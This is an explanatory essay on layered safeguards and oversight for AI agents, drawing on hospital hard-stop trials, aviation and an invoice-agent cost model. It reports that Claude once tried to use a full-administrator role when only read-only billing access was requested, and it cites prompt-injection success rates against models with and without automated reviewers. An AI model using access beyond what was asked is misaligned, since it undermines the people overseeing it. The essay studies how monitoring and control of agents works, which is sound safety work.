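The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the check missed 11.0%. If these failures were independent, both would miss about 100 of the same commands (9.5%). The actual number was 110 (10.4%).

Those totals differ only slightly, but the two safeguards clearly overlap. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If every command were an independent test, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

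The testers added so little mainly because they missed most of the commands themselves. Even if their failures had been independent of the automated check's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. A company that relied on human approval would cut misses from 86.4% to 10.4% by adding the check. If it already had the check, having someone read every prompt would cut misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

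These figures are much weaker evidence about trained reviewers who have time and their own sources of information. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of dangerous actions. The reviewer and the check together would miss 4.4% if their failures were independent, or 7.7% under the formula for high dependence in the NRC's 1983 handbook. Either would be a worthwhile improvement on the 11% that the check misses alone.

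The experiment also tested the two safeguards separately. People may look less carefully at a command when they know that software has already approved it, but a reviewer who sees only the doubtful cases has more time for each. Only a test of both safeguards together could show which effect is larger.

A layer's measured contribution also depends on what the other layers have already stopped. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer let through roughly three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without Anthropic's automated check and never succeeded with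 it. Because almost no attacks remained for the check to stop, this test cannot show how well it would protect a model that had already gone wrong.

### A trial of a hard stop in hospitals

The closest thing to a direct trial of a hard limit against a softer safeguard comes from medicine. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to one of two safeguards. Both concerned the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take the two together are much more likely to bleed.

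In one group, the ordering software blocked the second drug unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needed both. The other group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Usual pharmacist intervention |
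|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block was far more effective, but the trial ended early, after about six months. Four patients who needed a drug immediately had received it late: two the antibiotic and two warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university health system involved, none of the four came to harm. The ethics board had initially rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously better that giving the other group the usual safeguard would be unethical.

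At the usual group's rate, clinicians would have given about 26 desired responses to the 194 near-hard stops, so the block prevented about 85 additional orders, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the block did more good than harm depends on how many serious bleeds it avoided and how dangerous the delays could have been. The main measure cannot be used to determine this because it counts every withheld order as a success, even when the patient needed the treatment.

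*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 articles, most of which found improvements, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Only four studies compared hard stops with alerts that clinicians could easily dismiss. Hard stops did better in three, and the fourth found no difference. None of the four compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm.

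Clinicians also found ways around hard stops. Doctors at one hospital avoided a template because it required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another study, users seem to have entered false data to stay below the threshold for a stop. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where designers had involved them and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to how rarely the stops appeared.

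An alert can also achieve its immediate aim and still harm patients. A later review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found mostly beneficial effects across 69 studies, but it cites a hospital where surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics for heart surgery.

Hard stops work better when a mistaken stop does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They overrode only 3% of the stops, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. A patient whose recent result is already on file usually loses little by waiting for a repeat test, unlike a patient waiting for warfarin.

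### Matching safeguards to the hazard

The Philadelphia block used software to enforce a precise rule, but it caused problems because some patients needed both drugs and could not safely wait. A designer therefore has to consider several features of a hazard together.

| Question about the hazard | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the harm happen before a person could respond? | Limit the actions or their rate, or install an automatic trip | Consider an alarm and a trained operator |
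| Can someone undo the action? | Let it proceed and review it soon afterwards | Block it, or hold it for approval |
| Can a designer state exactly what to forbid? | Use a fixed rule | Use a classifier or a person, with a cap on the possible loss |
| Is it safe to stop the system? | Stop it whenever a safeguard fails or is in doubt | Switch to a backup controller, or shut down in stages |
| Does legitimate work often cross the limit? | Hold the action and provide a quick route to an exception | Block the action outright |
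| Might the system look for a way around the limit? | Enforce the limit where the system cannot reach it | A simpler safeguard inside the system may be enough |

Speed matters first because there may be no time for a person to intervene. The F-16's collision-avoidance system can act less than four seconds before impact, too late to ask anyone for approval. The crew of Qantas flight 32, by contrast, had almost two hours to deal with damage that no designer had anticipated.

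A company should do more checking beforehand when an action is hard to undo. If a coding agent edits a file that the company has backed up, someone can restore it the next day, so a daily review may be enough. If the agent emails the file to a stranger, a daily review comes too late to prevent the disclosure.

Some acts are easy to forbid exactly, such as sending money to an account outside the supplier register. Whether to block others depends on what the user wanted. In one case Anthropic describes, its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check compared the role with the request and stopped the action. A ban on that role would also have blocked the administrators who needed it.

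The answers can conflict. An aircraft's flight controls must respond too quickly for human approval, but nobody can just switch them off. The sensible choice is a narrow automatic correction that leaves the pilots enough control to recover, as in Boeing's redesign of MCAS. For a drug that some patients need urgently, a hospital could hold the order for a pharmacist who is immediately available and can release it within minutes. The Philadelphia hospitals returned to a similar arrangement, in which a pharmacist calls when a clinician orders both drugs. However, clinicians in the trial gave the desired response only 13.5% of the time with the usual intervention, so the hospitals gave up much of the block's effect.

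### The cost of false stops and missed harms

A company can compare safeguards by adding up what each is likely to cost in a year:

expected cost = running cost + F × C + H × m × L

F is the number of false stops and C is the cost of each. H is the number of harmful actions attempted, m is the share the safeguard misses, and L is the loss from each missed action.

Suppose the company's invoice agent handles 50,000 invoices a year, 50 of them false, and each false invoice it pays costs the company $5,000. Staff time costs $60 an hour, and wrongly holding a genuine payment costs $30. A person who approves every payment spends 100 minutes a day and catches 40% of false invoices, while a classifier catches 80%. Each wrongly stops 1% of genuine invoices. A clerk could instead spend 100 minutes a day phoning suppliers about the ten most unusual invoices, which would catch 90% of the false ones.

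| Safeguard | Staff time and false stops | False invoices paid | Loss to fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| A person approves every payment | $40,000 | 30 | $150,000 | $190,000 |
| A classifier holds suspicious payments | $15,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| A clerk phones about unusual invoices | $25,000 | 5 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Classifier and phone calls, if they fail independently | $40,000 | 1 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
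| Classifier and phone calls, if the classifier misses half of what the calls miss | $40,000 | 2.5 | $12,500 | $52,500 |

With these figures, adding the classifier to the phone calls saves $5,000 a year if the two fail independently. If the classifier misses half of the false invoices that the calls miss, adding it costs $2,500 a year more than it saves. The company should measure how much their misses overlap by planting false invoices and recording which ones get past both.

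By the same reasoning, holding a single payment is worthwhile if the chance that the invoice is false exceeds a threshold of C/(C + L). With these costs, the threshold is 30/5,030, or about 0.6%, so the company should be willing to hold payments that are almost certainly genuine, as long as each hold costs little. If the delay could cost $500 because a supplier would stop a delivery, the threshold rises to about 9%.

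If the company compares only average costs, it may overlook a loss it could not survive. Fifty frauds of $5,000 add as much to the expected cost as one fraud of $250,000, but the large one might leave the company unable to pay its staff. The company should therefore first cap each payment and total unreviewed spending based on what it can afford to lose, then use expected costs to choose among the remaining safeguards. Where accidents could kill people, regulators often set a maximum frequency for them, as in the petrol tank example, so that a plant cannot trade lives against lost production without limit.

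For the invoice agent, most answers to the questions in the earlier table favour built-in limits. The agent works faster than anyone can check, some payments are irreversible, pausing is safe, and a fraudster may try to redirect the agent. The company should therefore keep the bank credential away from the agent, allow only registered accounts, and enforce the caps at the bank connection. The company cannot write an exact rule for detecting a well-forged invoice, so people are most useful for phoning to check the few unusual invoices. An automatic freeze can handle bursts of suspicious payments, and frequent checks against the bank's records can reveal slow frauds that stay under every threshold.

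### Who should have the last word

Safety researchers and engineers disagree about how far to carry this preference for built-in limits. Fokou would treat an AI agent as fully untrusted and make the system safe even if the agent's training has completely failed. This resembles a long-established design in the OpenSSH remote-login software, which handles outside connections in a process with few privileges so that an attacker who takes over that process cannot perform privileged operations. Fokou also thinks constant human approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

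The evidence from coding agents supports enforcing limits outside the model, but doing so concentrates trust. In Fokou's Parallax, the software that judges actions, the tools that carry them out and the system for undoing them all run in one trusted process. A flaw in that process could disable all three at once, so they are not fully independent layers. Someone also has to write the policy and notice when it no longer fits the work.

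Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, emphasise this last problem. They argue that automation with great authority can be wrong, hard to understand and difficult to redirect when it meets conditions its designers did not expect. Skilled people therefore need to see what the system is doing, anticipate what it will do next and be able to take over. MCAS is a strong example because the crews could not easily tell what it was doing.

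Giving an expert final authority also carries a risk, because the expert can override a safeguard that is right, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen. Aircraft makers differ on whether to give pilots this authority. Airbus' flight-envelope protection normally stops pilots from exceeding its limits, while the controls of Boeing's 777 and 787 resist but let pilots exceed the limits by applying more force.

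The conflict is easier to resolve for the invoice agent than for an aircraft, because an expert has time to think while a payment is on hold. Letting the finance director make exceptions satisfies much of what Dekker and Woods ask for, and nobody has to approve 200 payments a day. This works only if the director can see why the system held a payment and still understands the business well enough to judge.

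The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding safeguards always helps. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose processes leave little slack. Safety devices add more parts and interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt. The Qantas 72 accident, which involved flight-envelope protection, also fits Perrow's argument.

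Safeguards on the invoice agent could interact too. Suppose the freeze is triggered by mistake and halts payments for four hours, and 100 genuine invoices pile up. When someone lifts the freeze, the agent sends payments as fast as the rate limit allows. If many are to new suppliers, their total crosses the threshold and triggers the freeze again. Staff might then raise the threshold to clear the backlog and forget to lower it.

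Perrow's argument is a good reason to prefer simple safeguards that share few parts with the system, and to test them together. It is a weaker reason to leave safeguards out, since two-out-of-three voting and flight-envelope protection both add complexity and still seem to make systems safer overall. Perrow's theory gives no estimate of how many accidents to expect with or without a given device, so deciding whether to include one also requires other evidence.

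Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, would start with the whole organisation. Her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a control problem that involves regulators, managers and operators as well as machines. Each level needs authority over the one below and accurate information about what is happening there. An accident can happen even when all the components work as specified, if their instructions conflict or someone acts on outdated information. On this view, a LOPA that multiplies failure rates can miss the most important causes, especially in software, which does not wear out at random as a valve does.

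Leveson's method asks how each control action could be unsafe. Applied to the invoice agent's freeze, it gives four cases:

- The freeze does not fire when the company needs it, because a forged register entry makes a fraudster look like an established supplier.
- It fires when stopping is harmful, for example just before the deadline for an insurance payment.
- It fires too late, because the counter waits for the bank to complete each payment.
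- Someone lifts it too soon, before finding out what caused it.

Only some of these are equipment failures. To prevent the others, the company has to decide who maintains the register, who can exempt an urgent payment and who can lift the freeze. This analysis produces no probabilities, so it cannot show which problem the company should spend money on first. The company could still use it to find what its LOPA has left out.
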